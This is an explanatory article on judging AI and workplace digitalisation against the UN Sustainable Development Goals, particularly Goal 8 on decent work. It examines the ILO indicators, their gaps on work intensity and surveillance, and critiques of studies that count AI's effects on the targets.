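# The Sustainable Development Goals as a standard for AI and digital technology at work

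## The goals, decent work and digital technology

In September 2015, the member states of the United Nations (UN) adopted the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which they aim to meet by 2030. The goals range from ending hunger to protecting the oceans. Goal 8, which covers work, combines economic growth with full employment and "decent work for all", a phrase that comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and workers set labour standards. Researchers, UN bodies and some companies now use Goal 8 and several related goals to assess digitalisation, meaning the spread of digital technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), in how work is organised and done. They want to know whether a scheduling program, a factory robot or a delivery app brings working life closer to these goals.

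*Transforming Our World* (2015), the United Nations resolution that contains the goals, names unemployment, particularly among the young, as a major concern. The next paragraph describes the potential of information and communications technology to speed up human progress. The resolution doesn't connect the two, so anyone who judges AI by the goals has to make that connection themselves.

### How the 2030 Agenda is built

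The resolution, known as the 2030 Agenda, sets out 17 goals, which are broad aspirations, and 169 more specific targets. Each target carries the number of its goal. Target 8.5, for instance, is full employment and decent work for all. A letter in place of the second number (8.a, 8.b) marks a target about the means of achieving the goal, such as aid or national strategies. Goal 8 has twelve targets in all.

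The bottom layer consists of indicators, the statistics that officials use to track each target. Indicator 8.5.2, the unemployment rate, is one of those for target 8.5. A group of statistical experts drew up the list, and the General Assembly adopted it in July 2017, almost two years after the goals themselves. The United Nations' *SDG Indicators* now has 251 entries but only 234 different indicators, because thirteen of them serve more than one target. The targets are political promises with fixed wording, but statisticians refine the list of indicators every year and made 36 major changes in 2020. The indicators cover only the parts of a target that statisticians have so far agreed to count.

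Governments described the goals and targets as "integrated and indivisible", and the UN still treats them all as equally important, as its *Note to the reader* (2026) confirms for the latest progress report. This makes it hard to judge a technology that raises productivity but eliminates jobs, because the Agenda doesn't rank one effect above the other. The Agenda also leaves governments considerable discretion, since they agreed to take account of "different national realities" and each kept full sovereignty over its own economic activity.

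The goals are not legally binding. The United Nations expects governments to "take ownership" of them and set up national frameworks. The main check on this is the Voluntary National Review, a report that each government writes about itself and presents at the High-level Political Forum, an annual UN meeting. A government decides when to report and largely what to include, and it faces no penalty for missing a target. An ILO convention, by contrast, binds every state that ratifies it. The ILO's conference adopted a convention on platform work in June 2026 (eTrade for all, 2026).

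Nearly all states go along with the goals, and the legal scholar Guiry, in *Why do states adhere to the Sustainable Development Goals*, identifies six factors behind this: the role of law, the legitimacy of the framework, reciprocity, reputation, national self-interest and a sense of moral duty. These factors may well influence a ministry, but they do not give a warehouse worker a claim under the goals against an employer whose software sets too fast a pace.

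### Decent work and the making of Goal 8

The idea of decent work is older than the goals. Juan Somavia, a Chilean diplomat who had just become the ILO's Director-General, introduced it in 1999 in a report called *Decent Work*. He defined the organisation's main purpose as promoting opportunities for women and men to obtain decent and productive work in conditions of freedom, equity, security and human dignity. He also wanted to widen the ILO's attention beyond employees with regular contracts to the self-employed, home workers and others whom labour law tends not to cover. That breadth is one reason the concept applies fairly easily to people who earn their living through an app.

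Somavia gave decent work four objectives, and the ILO has kept them:

- employment, meaning enough productive jobs;
- rights at work, among them freedom to join a union and freedom from forced labour, child labour and discrimination;
- social protection, such as pensions, sick pay and insurance against unemployment;
- social dialogue, the ILO's term for negotiation and consultation among governments, employers and workers.

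In 2008 the ILO's members declared the four objectives of decent work inseparable. On that view, a delivery company that creates thousands of jobs without sick pay or any way for workers to bargain has met one objective but failed on others, and creating jobs does not make up for those failures.

Experts from governments, unions and employers' organisations met in Geneva later in 2008 to make the idea measurable, and agreed on a framework of eleven elements. Ten describe work: employment opportunities; adequate earnings and productive work; decent working time; combining work, family and personal life; work that should be abolished; stability and security; equal opportunity and treatment; a safe work environment; social security; and the representation of workers and employers. The eleventh, the country's economic and social context, helps analysts interpret the other ten.

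How hard people have to work and how much control they have over how they do it both matter a great deal with digital technology, but neither has its own element in that list. ILO Director-General Gilbert Houngbo has since included both under job quality, alongside wages, working time, safety and opportunities to learn, in *A moment of choice* (2026), his report on AI to the organisation's annual conference.

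The UN's short definition of decent work is narrower than the ILO's. The UN's page on Goal 8 describes decent work as productive opportunities that bring a fair income, security at work, social protection for families, and prospects for personal development and social integration. It leaves out union rights and social dialogue. The choice of definition can therefore change how a technology is judged. Software that schedules safe shifts for well-paid workers could meet the UN's definition even if the workers had no say in it, but under the ILO's definition their exclusion would be a defect.

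The Millennium Development Goals, the UN's previous set, at first had no employment target; governments added one under the poverty goal in 2007. When a working group of the General Assembly began to draft the new goals, it put economic growth and decent work under separate headings. Damian Grimshaw, then the ILO's research director, recalled in BusinessGreen's *SDG8* that the original plan was for two goals. He thought it "a very smart thing" to join them in Goal 8, because anyone who chose growth and productivity would then also have to consider decent work.

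His argument is sound on the drafting, but the merger also lets a company or a ministry claim progress on Goal 8 from growth alone. BusinessGreen observed that almost any credible corporate strategy could pass for a contribution to the goal. The joint goal also hasn't kept growth and decent work together in practice. In the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs' *Summary of the Expert Group Meeting on SDG8* (2025), 65 experts and practitioners saw a persistent disconnect between economic growth and improvements in the quality of employment.

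### The targets that touch work

Ten targets bear most directly on technology at work, six from Goal 8 and four from the goals on gender equality, industry and inequality. In plain words, governments promised to:

- 8.2: raise productivity through diversification, technological upgrading and innovation, with a focus on high-value and labour-intensive sectors;
- 8.3: support the creation of decent jobs, and help small firms to grow and to enter the formal economy;
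- 8.5: achieve full and productive employment and decent work for all by 2030, with equal pay for work of equal value;
- 8.6: substantially cut the share of young people who are in neither work, education nor training, by 2020;
- 8.7: end forced labour and modern slavery, and end all child labour by 2025;
- 8.8: protect labour rights and provide safe workplaces for all workers, including migrants and people in precarious jobs;
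- 5.4: recognise and value unpaid care and housework, through public services and fairer sharing at home;
- 5.5: secure women's full participation and equal chances of leadership in political, economic and public life;
- 9.2: make industrialisation inclusive and sustainable, and raise industry's share of jobs and output;
- 10.4: adopt tax, wage and social protection policies that bring greater equality.

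Only target 8.2 refers to technology, which it treats as a means to productivity. The same target favours labour-intensive sectors, although technological upgrading often allows a firm to produce more with fewer people. The drafters did not address this tension. The deadlines for target 8.6 and the child labour part of target 8.7 have also passed, and the United Nations acknowledges that the world missed the child labour deadline.

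The four targets from outside Goal 8 cover effects that a count of jobs would miss. When a programmer works from home, paid work shares a place with cooking and childcare, so target 5.4 applies. If AI reduces the number of junior posts from which firms promote their managers, it could affect 5.5 as well as 8.6. A highly automated factory can raise industry's share of output while lowering its share of employment, which advances one half of 9.2 and sets back the other. Target 10.4 concerns how wages, taxes and benefits distribute the gains.

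### The technologies

"Digital technology at work" covers at least five things. Generative AI produces text, images or computer code on request. Houngbo explains in the ILO report that earlier automation mostly affected manual and repetitive work, while generative AI also affects non-routine tasks that involve communication and judgement. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. The software can be quite simple, such as a tool that counts keystrokes and sends the total to a supervisor as a measure of performance.

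Digital platforms organise paid work between customers and workers, either on location, such as driving and delivery, or online, such as freelance design and labelling data for AI systems. Remote work depends on networks and shared software more than on AI. It expanded abruptly in 2020. In *Digitalisation and Decent Work for All*, Ryder (2020), then head of the ILO, argued that the benefits of remote work would depend on protection for workers and wider digital access. Industrial automation uses robots and control systems in factories and warehouses, and manufacturers increasingly combine these systems with AI.

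These technologies often occur together. A food courier works through a platform and under algorithmic management. Someone in Nairobi who labels images may be both a platform worker and a remote worker, whose labels are used to train a generative AI model. It is hard to assess a claim that "AI" has made work better or worse without knowing which of these technologies is involved and who is using it on whom.

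AI's abilities are changing fastest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write for the evaluation group METR that public models are rapidly improving in the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. In the group's original results that length doubled every four months, and its November 2026 update found some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are still weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

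AI that can complete a long task may still be unable to do a whole job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading its results as the share of jobs that AI could take over. The people METR compares AI with are closer to new hires than to employees who know the business, and most of its tasks come from software and related fields. Most real jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. For the goals, capability data show what employers might be able to do, but evidence from workplaces is needed to show whether they have done it and how it has affected pay, hours or hiring.

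### Classifying, measuring and directing

People who apply the goals to technology do three different things with them, and confusion sets in when they slide from one to another.

The simplest way to use the goals as a standard is to classify a technology's effects under them. Ryder did this in 2020 when he set productivity, new jobs and better work-life balance against insecurity, more intense work and poorer mental well-being, and tied all of these to Goal 8. Suppose a warehouse installs software to set the pace at which its staff pick goods. Higher output per worker belongs under target 8.2, fewer new hires under 8.5, and injuries under 8.8. This classification is useful because it identifies effects that the software's buyer may never have considered. However, it doesn't measure the size of those effects, and it depends on judgement. For example, the pickers' loss of control over their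 own pace doesn't fit neatly under any of the targets.

Measuring these effects is harder, because an analyst needs a statistic for each one and an estimate of what would have happened without the software, perhaps from similar warehouses that did not install it. National indicators seldom allow this comparison because they are averages for a whole country. A fall in unemployment while AI spreads, for example, does not show that AI caused the fall. The statistics also have gaps where technology has changed work most. The experts convened by the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs in 2025 noted that existing frameworks capture platform work and other non-standard employment poorly.

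The most ambitious use of the goals is to steer technology by influencing which systems companies develop and how employers use them, instead of compensating people afterwards. In the warehouse, managers and staff could agree on a maximum pace before anyone switches the software on. On a larger scale, governments could fund research into tools that assist workers or set conditions on what they buy. These measures require someone who has both the power to change the design and a reason to do so, and the goals provide at most the reason.

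Houngbo has made steering technology the ILO's official position. In the ILO report he rejects the idea that technological change is an irresistible force with the same results everywhere, and he calls for "a proactive role in shaping its direction". He made the same point in October 2026 in an interview with a representative of Greece's Economic and Social Council, published by Skai.gr as *Γενικός Διευθυντής της Διεθνούς Οργάνωσης Εργασίας* (2026). He said AI should ultimately be judged by more than its technical advances, including whether it creates better jobs, stronger businesses, and more inclusive and resilient societies.

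Houngbo's wording is close to Goal 8 and just as loose. He did not specify better for whom, or compared with what, and he put stronger businesses next to better jobs without saying which takes priority. The wording suits an organisation in which employers' delegates hold a quarter of the conference votes. Many of the people who write principles for AI have also yet to take it up. An ILO paper found that fewer than one in five AI ethics guidelines mention international labour standards, according to Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026).

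## How the goals measure work

Officials track work under Goal 8 mainly through seven indicators. The ILO compiles all seven and publishes a sheet defining each one and explaining how to calculate it. The world figures below come from *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), by the UN Statistics Division. The country counts come from the ILO's sheets, cited as *SDG indicator metadata* (2025) for unemployment and labour rights and *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) for the rest.

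| Indicator | Subject | Latest world figure | Countries and territories with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2.1 | Growth in output per worker | 1.7% (2025) | 188 |
| 8.3.1 | Workers in informal employment | 57.9% (2025) | 140 |
| 8.5.1 | Average hourly earnings | none | 130 |
| 8.5.2 | Unemployment | 4.9% (2025) | 218 |
| 8.6.1 | Young people not in employment, education or training | 20.0% (2025) | 181 |
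| 8.8.1 | Injuries per 100,000 workers | none | 98 (fatal), 96 (non-fatal) |
| 8.8.2 | Labour rights, from 0 (best) to 10 (worst) | 4.83 (2024) | all ILO members |

### Output, jobs and pay

To calculate indicator 8.2.1, statisticians divide a country's gross domestic product (GDP), adjusted for inflation, by the number of people in work. They then report the percentage change from the previous year. Anyone who did paid work in the survey week counts as one person, whether they worked for five hours or sixty. Output per worker therefore rises when people get better tools or when they work longer or harder, and the ILO's formula cannot separate these causes.

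Job cuts can raise the figure too. If a firm with 100 employees learns to produce the same output with 90, its output per worker goes up by 11%. The national figure then rises slightly, whether the ten who lost their jobs find new ones or stay unemployed. Target 8.2 also includes a focus on labour-intensive sectors, but its only indicator doesn't measure this.

Indicator 8.3.1 is the share of workers in informal employment. An employee's job is informal if, in law or in practice, it falls outside labour law, income tax, social protection or certain benefits. Self-employed people are informal if their business is neither incorporated nor registered. The world share was 57.4% in 2015 and has hardly changed in a decade. The share ranges from 8.1% in Northern America and Europe to 88.6% in the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest.

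The ILO classifies people by their main job, because surveys seldom ask enough about a second one. An office clerk who delivers meals in the evening therefore counts as a formal worker, even if the evening job is insecure. A full-time courier registered as a business can also count as formal, even without sick pay. About a quarter of countries have no data on informality, so the ILO estimates their rates from factors such as GDP per person and urbanisation. If delivery apps changed informal work in one of those countries, the estimate would not reflect the change.

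For indicator 8.5.1, statistical offices calculate the average gross hourly pay of employees in the national currency. The ILO asks for separate figures by sex, age, occupation and disability. The gender pay gap is the difference between men's and women's average pay, as a percentage of the men's average. Since the indicator covers only employees, it leaves out couriers and drivers whom a platform treats as independent contractors.

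Average pay can also mislead when the mix of jobs changes. Suppose a firm employs three junior analysts at $15 an hour and one senior analyst at $45, for an average of $22.50. If AI takes over the work of two juniors and the firm lets them go, the average rises to $30, although nobody has had a pay rise.

The extended report has a heading for hourly earnings with no figures or commentary under it. The ILO does not calculate regional or world averages for this indicator, which is understandable because countries report in their own currencies and use sources that cover different groups of workers. As a result, the main progress report on decent work has no global account of pay.

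The unemployment rate, indicator 8.5.2, is the share of the labour force who have no job, have looked for one in roughly the past month and are available to start. It fell by 1.1 percentage points between 2015 and 2025. The ILO warns that the rate's meaning is questionable in many developing countries, because people without unemployment insurance have to take whatever work they can find. A typist who loses her job to software and starts driving for an app the following week does not count as unemployed. If she stops looking for work instead, she drops out of the calculation. In *Decent work and economic growth*, its page on Goal 8, the UN Statistics Division acknowledges that record-low unemployment obscures "a deeper deficit of decent work".

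Indicator 8.6.1 looks like the best of the seven for detecting an effect of AI on entry-level jobs. It measures the share of people aged 15 to 24 who are not in employment, education or training. The share fell to 19.7% in 2023 and has risen slightly since, and the UN Statistics Division reports a projection of 20.2% by 2027. The indicator combines young people who are looking for work with those outside the labour force, some of them because of a disability or housework. The ILO cautions that the two groups need different policies.

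This indicator would not capture much of what AI might do to first jobs. A graduate who fails to find a junior programming post and works in a café counts as employed. If he enrols for a master's degree instead, he counts as in education, and the indicator excludes him once he turns 25. The world figure also depends heavily on regions such as Central and Southern Asia, where more than one in four young people are neither in work nor in education, compared with about one in ten in Northern America and Europe.

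### Injuries and labour rights

Indicator 8.8.1 consists of the rates of fatal and non-fatal occupational injuries. An occupational injury must result from an accident, such as a fall from a ladder. The ILO excludes diseases that develop through exposure over time, so a worker whose wrists wear out after two years at a pace set by software has an occupational disease and is not counted. Exhaustion and stress would normally be excluded for the same reason.

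Even accidents often go unreported, in rich countries as well as poor ones, and the ILO advises users to look at trends more than levels. If insurance records don't cover the self-employed, statisticians leave these workers out of the calculation entirely. The extended report has nothing on injuries, just as it has nothing on earnings, and again the ILO calculates no world average.

According to the ILO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025), trained lawyers turn legal texts into a number for the labour rights indicator, 8.8.2. They read six kinds of ILO document, including the reports of the experts who review how countries apply conventions and of the committee that examines complaints about freedom of association. The most important conventions for this indicator are No. 87, on the right to organise, and No. 98, on collective bargaining. If a country has not ratified one of these, the lawyers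 also examine its national law on the rights that convention covers.

The lawyers check these texts against 180 criteria, each of which is a type of violation in law or in practice. Examples are the killing of trade unionists, the exclusion of certain workers from the right to join a union, and a ban on all political activity by unions. A criterion gets a 1 if at least one text reports the violation and a 0 otherwise. More reports of the same violation don't raise the score, because the texts often refer to one another.

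Next, the ILO multiplies each 1 by a weight. The weights come from labour law experts who answered two rounds of email surveys without knowing one another's identity, a technique called the Delphi method. Adding up the results gives a total, *x*, which the ILO converts to a scale from 0 to 10:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x \times 10}{95}$$

The ILO set the maximum total at 95, somewhat above the highest it had found for real countries, and treats any higher total as 95. In its worked example, an invented country has 15 violations whose weights add up to 27.05. Multiplying that total by 10 and dividing by 95 gives a score of 2.85.

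The weights differ little. The killing or disappearance of a trade unionist has a weight of 2.00, only about a quarter more than the 1.59 for infringing a union's right to run its own finances. The coding is also all or nothing, so a country where the texts report one killing gets the same mark on that criterion as a country where they report fifty.

The ILO makes a larger correction for total bans, adding 3.5 points to the score of a country with all-encompassing violations, such as general prohibitions on unions and on collective bargaining. That addition is larger than the example country's total score, which includes the points for killings.

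The world score, an average that gives more weight to countries with more workers, worsened from 4.54 in 2015 to 4.83 in 2024, after reaching 4.88 in 2023. The UN Statistics Division puts the deterioration since 2015 at 6.4%, or 12.9% if every country counts equally. Under the scoring formula, the rise of 0.29 points corresponds to about 2.8 weighted points. With weights like those in the example, and leaving total bans aside, that is about one and a half additional violations per country. Bangladesh, Indonesia and the Philippines accounted for much of the slight recovery in 2024, when four-fifths of countries had the same score as the year before.

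A score also depends on how much information the ILO receives about a country. Where unions are too weak to complain, the texts may contain few violations, and the ILO attaches a warning to scores that look unreliable for this reason. It also says the indicator is not a tool for comparing countries, since reporting duties differ between countries that have ratified the conventions and those that have not. The indicator's full title includes the words "by sex and migrant status", and target 8.8 singles out migrant women for protection, but neither breakdown exists.

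### Using the figures to judge a technology

None of the seven indicators shows who uses which tool. Depending on the subject, the ILO asks countries for breakdowns by sex, age, occupation, disability, migrant status or sector, but never by whether people work with AI or under algorithmic management. Occupation is the most useful of these because a researcher could compare pay in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks with pay in other occupations. But of the seven indicators, the ILO requires this breakdown only for hourly earnings, and pay in the two groups might have diverged for reasons other than AI.

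Tracing a change in a national figure to a technology is even harder. The UN Statistics Division's commentary attributes weak growth in output per worker to economic uncertainty, low investment and the uneven spread of new technologies, without estimating how much each contributed. If growth rose from 1.7% to 2% next year, AI might be the cause, but so might an investment boom or the closure of unproductive firms.

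Comparing countries does not isolate AI's effect on work. In its press release *Europe's workers value safety, trust and well-being*, Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reported that over 20% of workers in Sweden and Finland used generative AI in their jobs, compared with less than 5% in Italy and Greece. But Sweden and Greece already differed in wages, industries and union strength before workers began using generative AI. Comparing similar workplaces would be more reliable, but the indicators do not record which ones adopted AI or when.

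A serious effect can be too small to notice in national statistics. In a country with a labour force of 20 million, software that permanently put 20,000 people out of work would raise the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. Analysts could easily mistake a change that small for ordinary variation.

The data are also published with a delay. The ILO updates its estimates of output per worker once a year. The labour rights scores in the 2026 report are for 2024, and the injury data that the ILO submitted in March 2024 ended in 2022. Public AI models have improved a great deal since then.

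Goal 8 has no indicator for autonomy, work intensity or surveillance, so faster and more detailed statistics would still leave out a good deal. For example, a firm with 500 employees that processes insurance claims for other companies might install software that times every call, counts keystrokes and ranks staff each hour. Within six months, the average employee might handle 46 claims a day instead of 40, for the same pay and hours, and the firm could sell the extra capacity.

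Output per worker has gone up by 15%, so the firm contributes slightly to progress on indicator 8.2.1. The other six indicators do not change, because the staff have the same formal contracts and hourly pay, and no one has lost a job or had an accident. Some employees now have headaches and aching wrists, but these came on gradually, so they do not count as injuries. If every firm in the country did the same, the government could report excellent productivity growth and no decline on the other six.

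Even if the software interfered with union activity, the labour rights indicator would not change either, unless an ILO body wrote about the monitoring or a relevant law changed. In *Decent Work Drives Change* (2025), the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) describes a warning from the United Steelworkers, an American union, that apps on phones and wearable devices could let employers learn instantly of workers' private consultations with their representatives. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that deals with union rights, has investigated complaints of this kind, but the ILO's lawyers do not code findings by national agencies.

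The indicators can also miss improvements. Suppose a law firm introduces an AI drafting tool, finds that its staff can finish a week's work in four days, and gives them Fridays off on full pay. Output per worker, which indicator 8.2.1 tracks, stays the same even though output per hour rises. Average hourly earnings go up, but a reader could not tell from the figures whether the week had become shorter or pay had risen.

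A statistician might object that the indicators were never meant to be used this way. They exist to check whether countries are making progress on the goals that governments adopted, and they are informative for that purpose. For example, they show that informal employment stagnated over the past decade, which is important whatever part technology played in it.

National figures are a reasonable choice, because no statistical office could audit every firm's software. A minister who cites low unemployment as proof that a tool is harmless is misusing the figure. But this does not explain why whole subjects are missing, such as the pace of work and workers' autonomy. Statisticians can measure both across a country by asking a sample of workers, much as they already do for unemployment. Cost is a more convincing explanation. Fewer than 100 countries supply data on workplace injuries, an old and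 fairly simple subject, so a worldwide survey of work intensity is probably a long way off.

### Fuller measures of job quality

The ILO had a longer list of statistics before the goals existed. Its manual on decent work indicators follows a framework experts drew up in 2008, and the sheets for several Goal 8 indicators cite the manual. It includes excessive working hours and union membership, which the seven indicators leave out. Figures on hours would help to distinguish a country that produces more because people have better tools from one where people work longer, but they would not show the faster pace at the claims firm, where hours stayed the same.

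Trade unions have built indices of their own. The International Trade Union Confederation's index covers 150 countries and averages four scores: economic well-being, employment quality, labour vulnerability (workers' exposure to risk and lack of protection) and labour rights. Each score runs from 70 to 130, and 100 is the world average. In 2025, high-income countries scored 111.7 overall and low-income countries scored 83.0.

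Showing the four scores separately helps to reveal economic growth without labour rights. Asia scored 103.8 for economic well-being but only 85.8 for labour rights. Its overall score of 97.7 obscures that gap because the better scores offset the poor one, bringing the total close to the world average. Letting scores offset each other is hard to reconcile with the ILO's position that the objectives of decent work are inseparable. Since 100 is the average of all countries, a score shows how a country compares with others, so a country with poor conditions may still score well if conditions are poor nearly everywhere.

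The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has a similar index for the EU. A score of 100 equals the EU average for 2010, so the index can show whether conditions are improving over time, but it has no separate score for labour rights. The ITUC and the ETUC both advocate for workers, and they chose what to include. The ITUC draws its data from official international sources, so its index is likely to have many of the same gaps about software.

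Surveys of workers come closest to filling the gap. Eurofound has run one since 1990. Its early work concentrated on pay, hours and safety, and it later added autonomy, work intensity and psychosocial risks such as stress, as Eurofound's *Trends in job quality* explains. The latest round covered more than 36,000 workers in 35 countries, according to Agence Europe's *Eurofound observes improvements in job quality over last decade*. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2026) assesses jobs on seven dimensions. Two of them, work intensity and "skills and discretion", have no indicator under Goal 8. The others are pay, career prospects, working hours, and the social and physical conditions of the workplace.

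At the claims firm, such a survey could record the faster pace under work intensity and the loss of control under skills and discretion. It can also detect changes that affect only some workers. In the 2024 round, Eurofound found that work intensity had worsened for women but improved for men.

The survey also asks about technology, so researchers can compare the jobs of people who use a tool with those of people who do not. In 2024, 12% of workers said they used generative AI at work, a figure that is probably well out of date. Eurofound's *A new world of work* found that algorithmic management was still limited overall but already influenced how some sectors allocate tasks and monitor performance.

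These comparisons do not establish what effect a tool has had, because people who use generative AI may have had more autonomy and better pay before they started. Eurofound also concludes that technology is creating new tasks rather than destroying jobs, but a survey of people in work is poor evidence for this because it misses anyone who lost a job and has not found another. To find out how the monitoring software affected the claims firm's staff, researchers would have to interview them before it arrived and again some months later, including those who had left.

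## Matching the effects of AI to the targets

A before-and-after study of the claims firm would show how the monitoring software changed people's jobs, but someone would still have to decide which of the 169 targets those changes help or harm. *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020) attempts this for AI in general by checking every target for published evidence that AI could help or hinder it. Later researchers build on the paper and argue with it.

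### Ten experts and 169 targets

The experts in the study were its ten authors, whose fields included engineering, ecology, energy, ethics and AI. They counted software as AI if it could perceive, make decisions, predict, find patterns in data, communicate with people or reason. This definition covers software for weather forecasting and medical diagnosis as well as chatbots. Generative AI had hardly reached workplaces when they finished the study.

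The research team divided the goals among its members, with one or more main contributors searching the literature for each goal and others sometimes adding to the analysis. The team accepted published studies of real-world uses, laboratory studies, reports from bodies such as the UN, and documented commercial applications. It rejected media reports, public beliefs, educated guesses, and real-world uses without peer-reviewed research. A single published study was enough to link AI to a target, although nearly all targets had several.

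A reviewer who had not taken part in the first analysis then challenged the links and discussed them with the contributors until they agreed. Unlike the anonymous experts in the ILO's Delphi surveys, the ten co-authors talked to one another in meetings over about six months. In a short article about the project, *Opportunities and challenges of AI to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals*, the team recalled that deciding what counted as relevant evidence was one of the hardest parts.

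Their treatment of target 1.1, on ending extreme poverty, shows how generous the test was. They counted AI as a help because it can find poor areas in satellite images and so encourage international action. This information is useful, but it reduces poverty only if someone acts on it. They also counted AI as a hindrance to the same target because it may raise the qualifications that jobs require.

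In a preprint with the same title, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2019) listed who assessed each goal. Two people led on Goal 8, one from the AI Sustainability Center in Stockholm and one from a department of energy systems. A robotics researcher added to their analysis, and a scientist at an institute for freshwater ecology reviewed it. The team tried to give each goal a reviewer with different expertise from the main contributors, which is a sensible way to catch unstated assumptions. But none of the four gave an affiliation in labour research, and a specialist in working conditions might have drawn the links for Goal 8 differently.

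The team concluded that AI could help with 134 targets (79%) and hinder 59 (35%). The totals in the preprint were 128 and 58. Most of the increase came from the economic goals, where the published version added four targets that AI could help and one that it could hinder. When one study is enough to link AI to a target, reading more studies can raise both totals even if what AI does hasn't changed.

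For Goal 8, the team found that AI could help eleven of the twelve targets (92%) and hinder four (33%). Some of the evidence they discuss for the economic goals is only loosely about AI. They cite the pay gap between American graduates and high-school dropouts, which has widened since the mid-1970s. They also compare Detroit's three big carmakers in 1990 with Google, Apple and Facebook in 2014, which had almost the same revenue with about a ninth of the employees. These examples may indicate where automation leads, but AI can have played only a small part in a pay gap that began to widen fifty years ago.

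### Weighting the evidence

The evidence for a link could be anything from a large data set to a thought experiment, so Vinuesa and colleagues also graded every reference. Type A references (weight 1) used sophisticated tools and data on the specific issue and allowed general conclusions. Type B (0.75) used data but was hard to generalise, type C (0.5) was anecdotal, and type D (0.25) was purely theoretical or speculative. Including type D is odd because the study excluded educated guesses, and it must sometimes have been hard to tell a guess from a speculative paper.

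The team then gave each target two scores, the highest weight among its positive references and the highest weight among its negative ones. In the team's example, one type B study finds that AI helps a target, while a type A and a type D study find that AI harms it, so the target scores 0.75 for help and 1 for harm. Using the highest weight prevents a target from scoring well merely because many people have written about it. But the calculation leaves out studies that look for an effect and find none, so even ten such studies would not change the score.

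| Group of goals | Targets | AI could help | AI could hinder | Help, weighted | Hinder, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 82 | 67 (82%) | 31 (38%) | 77% | 25% |
| Economy | 60 | 42 (70%) | 20 (33%) | 55% | 23% |
| Environment | 27 | 25 (93%) | 8 (30%) | 85% | 12% |
| All | 169 | 134 (79%) | 59 (35%) | 71% | 23% |

Overall, the weighting cut the share of targets that AI could harm by about a third and the share it could help by only a tenth. In the economy group, which includes Goals 8, 9 and 10, the share AI could help fell more than the share it could harm. Vinuesa and colleagues suggest that this is because researchers have studied job displacement extensively, whereas current methods are worse at capturing the longer-term economic benefits of AI.

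*AI in Context and the Sustainable Development Goals* (Sætra, 2021) gives a second pair of figures for Goal 8, 77% for help and 25% for harm, and describes them as the shares of targets with proof. The 77% cannot be a share of twelve targets, because nine targets would make 75% and ten would make 83%. It is almost certainly the weighted score, with weights adding up to 9.25 out of a possible 12.

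The weights are a reasonable guide to how confident a reader should be that an effect exists, but they don't measure its size, so a harm with a low weighted score may still be large. As the team points out, AI researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good results, and harmful effects may take longer to study. If software damages workers' wrists over two years, the evidence will look speculative until somebody has followed them for that long. Many of the favourable studies come from laboratories, prototypes or small data sets.

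### Why the totals give no verdict

The 134 targets that AI could help and the 59 it could hinder add up to 193, but there are only 169 targets, so at least 24 are in both groups. In Goal 8, AI could help 11 of the 12 targets and hinder 4, so at least 3 are in both groups. The totals do not show which effect is stronger for any of these targets, so subtracting 59 from 134 does not give the net benefit of AI to the goals.

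Suppose two firms, each with 1,000 workers, introduce different scheduling programs:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker (8.2) | up 1% | up 10% |
| Jobs (8.5) | 5 created, 200 lost | 200 created, 5 lost |
| Serious accidents a year (8.8) | down from 20 to 19 | down from 20 to 10 |
| Targets helped | 3 | 3 |
| Targets harmed | 1 | 1 |

Both programs help three targets and harm one, since each creates some jobs and destroys others. Yet Firm A has a net loss of 195 jobs, while Firm B has a net gain of 195. Grading the evidence would not distinguish the programs either, because every entry would get a weight of 1 if both firms had excellent records.

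Counting also treats all targets as equally important. Target 8.9 is about sustainable tourism, so an AI booking service for rural guesthouses would count for as much as an effect on employment across the whole economy. The total also depends on the number of targets, which governments negotiated. They put full employment, decent work and equal pay together in target 8.5. If they had split these into three targets, the same effects of AI would have produced a different total.

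Vinuesa and colleagues did not calculate a net figure, and they warn that the analysis represents their own perspective and that the goals are a political compromise. Their study is a useful map of where published evidence exists, and it was the first to cover every target. The problem is that others repeat its figures as findings about AI's effects. The *AI for Good Impact Report* from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, does this by giving the 92% and 33% for Goal 8 under the heading "Impact". The *SDG Digital Acceleration Agenda* (2023), by ITU and the UN Development Programme, has a similar figure for digital technology in general, which it says can speed up progress on at least 70% of the targets. The same passage mentions risks from cyberthreats and AI but does not quantify them.

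A different counting rule can also change the results substantially. *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, a systematic review, matches each use that people have adopted to the goals it directly affects. It relates 44.4% of uses to Goal 9 and 11.4% to Goal 8, but none to Goal 5 on gender equality. Vinuesa's team had found evidence that AI could help with targets under every goal, including Goal 5. The two results are compatible because Vinuesa's team counted targets that AI might affect, while the review counted existing uses with a direct effect. Read alone, however, each would give a very different idea of what AI means for women.

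### AI as part of a larger system

Sætra, a social scientist in Norway, considers the 2020 study "a counting game" that overstates the benefits of AI. Beyond the problem of unequal effects, he argues that most of what AI does for poverty, water or energy comes through innovation and economic growth. A researcher who counts the innovation under Goal 9 and its consequences under half a dozen other goals counts one benefit seven times. This is a strong point, and it also applies within Goal 8, where a rise in output per worker that allows a firm to hire could count as a benefit of AI under both 8.2 and 8.5.

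He also observes that evidence of a benefit is often evidence of a possible harm. Criminals can, for instance, use models that detect money laundering to learn how to avoid detection. That is true, but like the laboratory studies of benefits, such evidence shows only what could happen.

Sætra instead treats AI as part of a sociotechnical system, which includes the technology and the companies, data, infrastructure and political and economic arrangements around it. He counts an effect only if AI is a main cause of it. For example, mobile phones have brought banking to people in poor countries, but AI gets no credit because phones could have done this without it.

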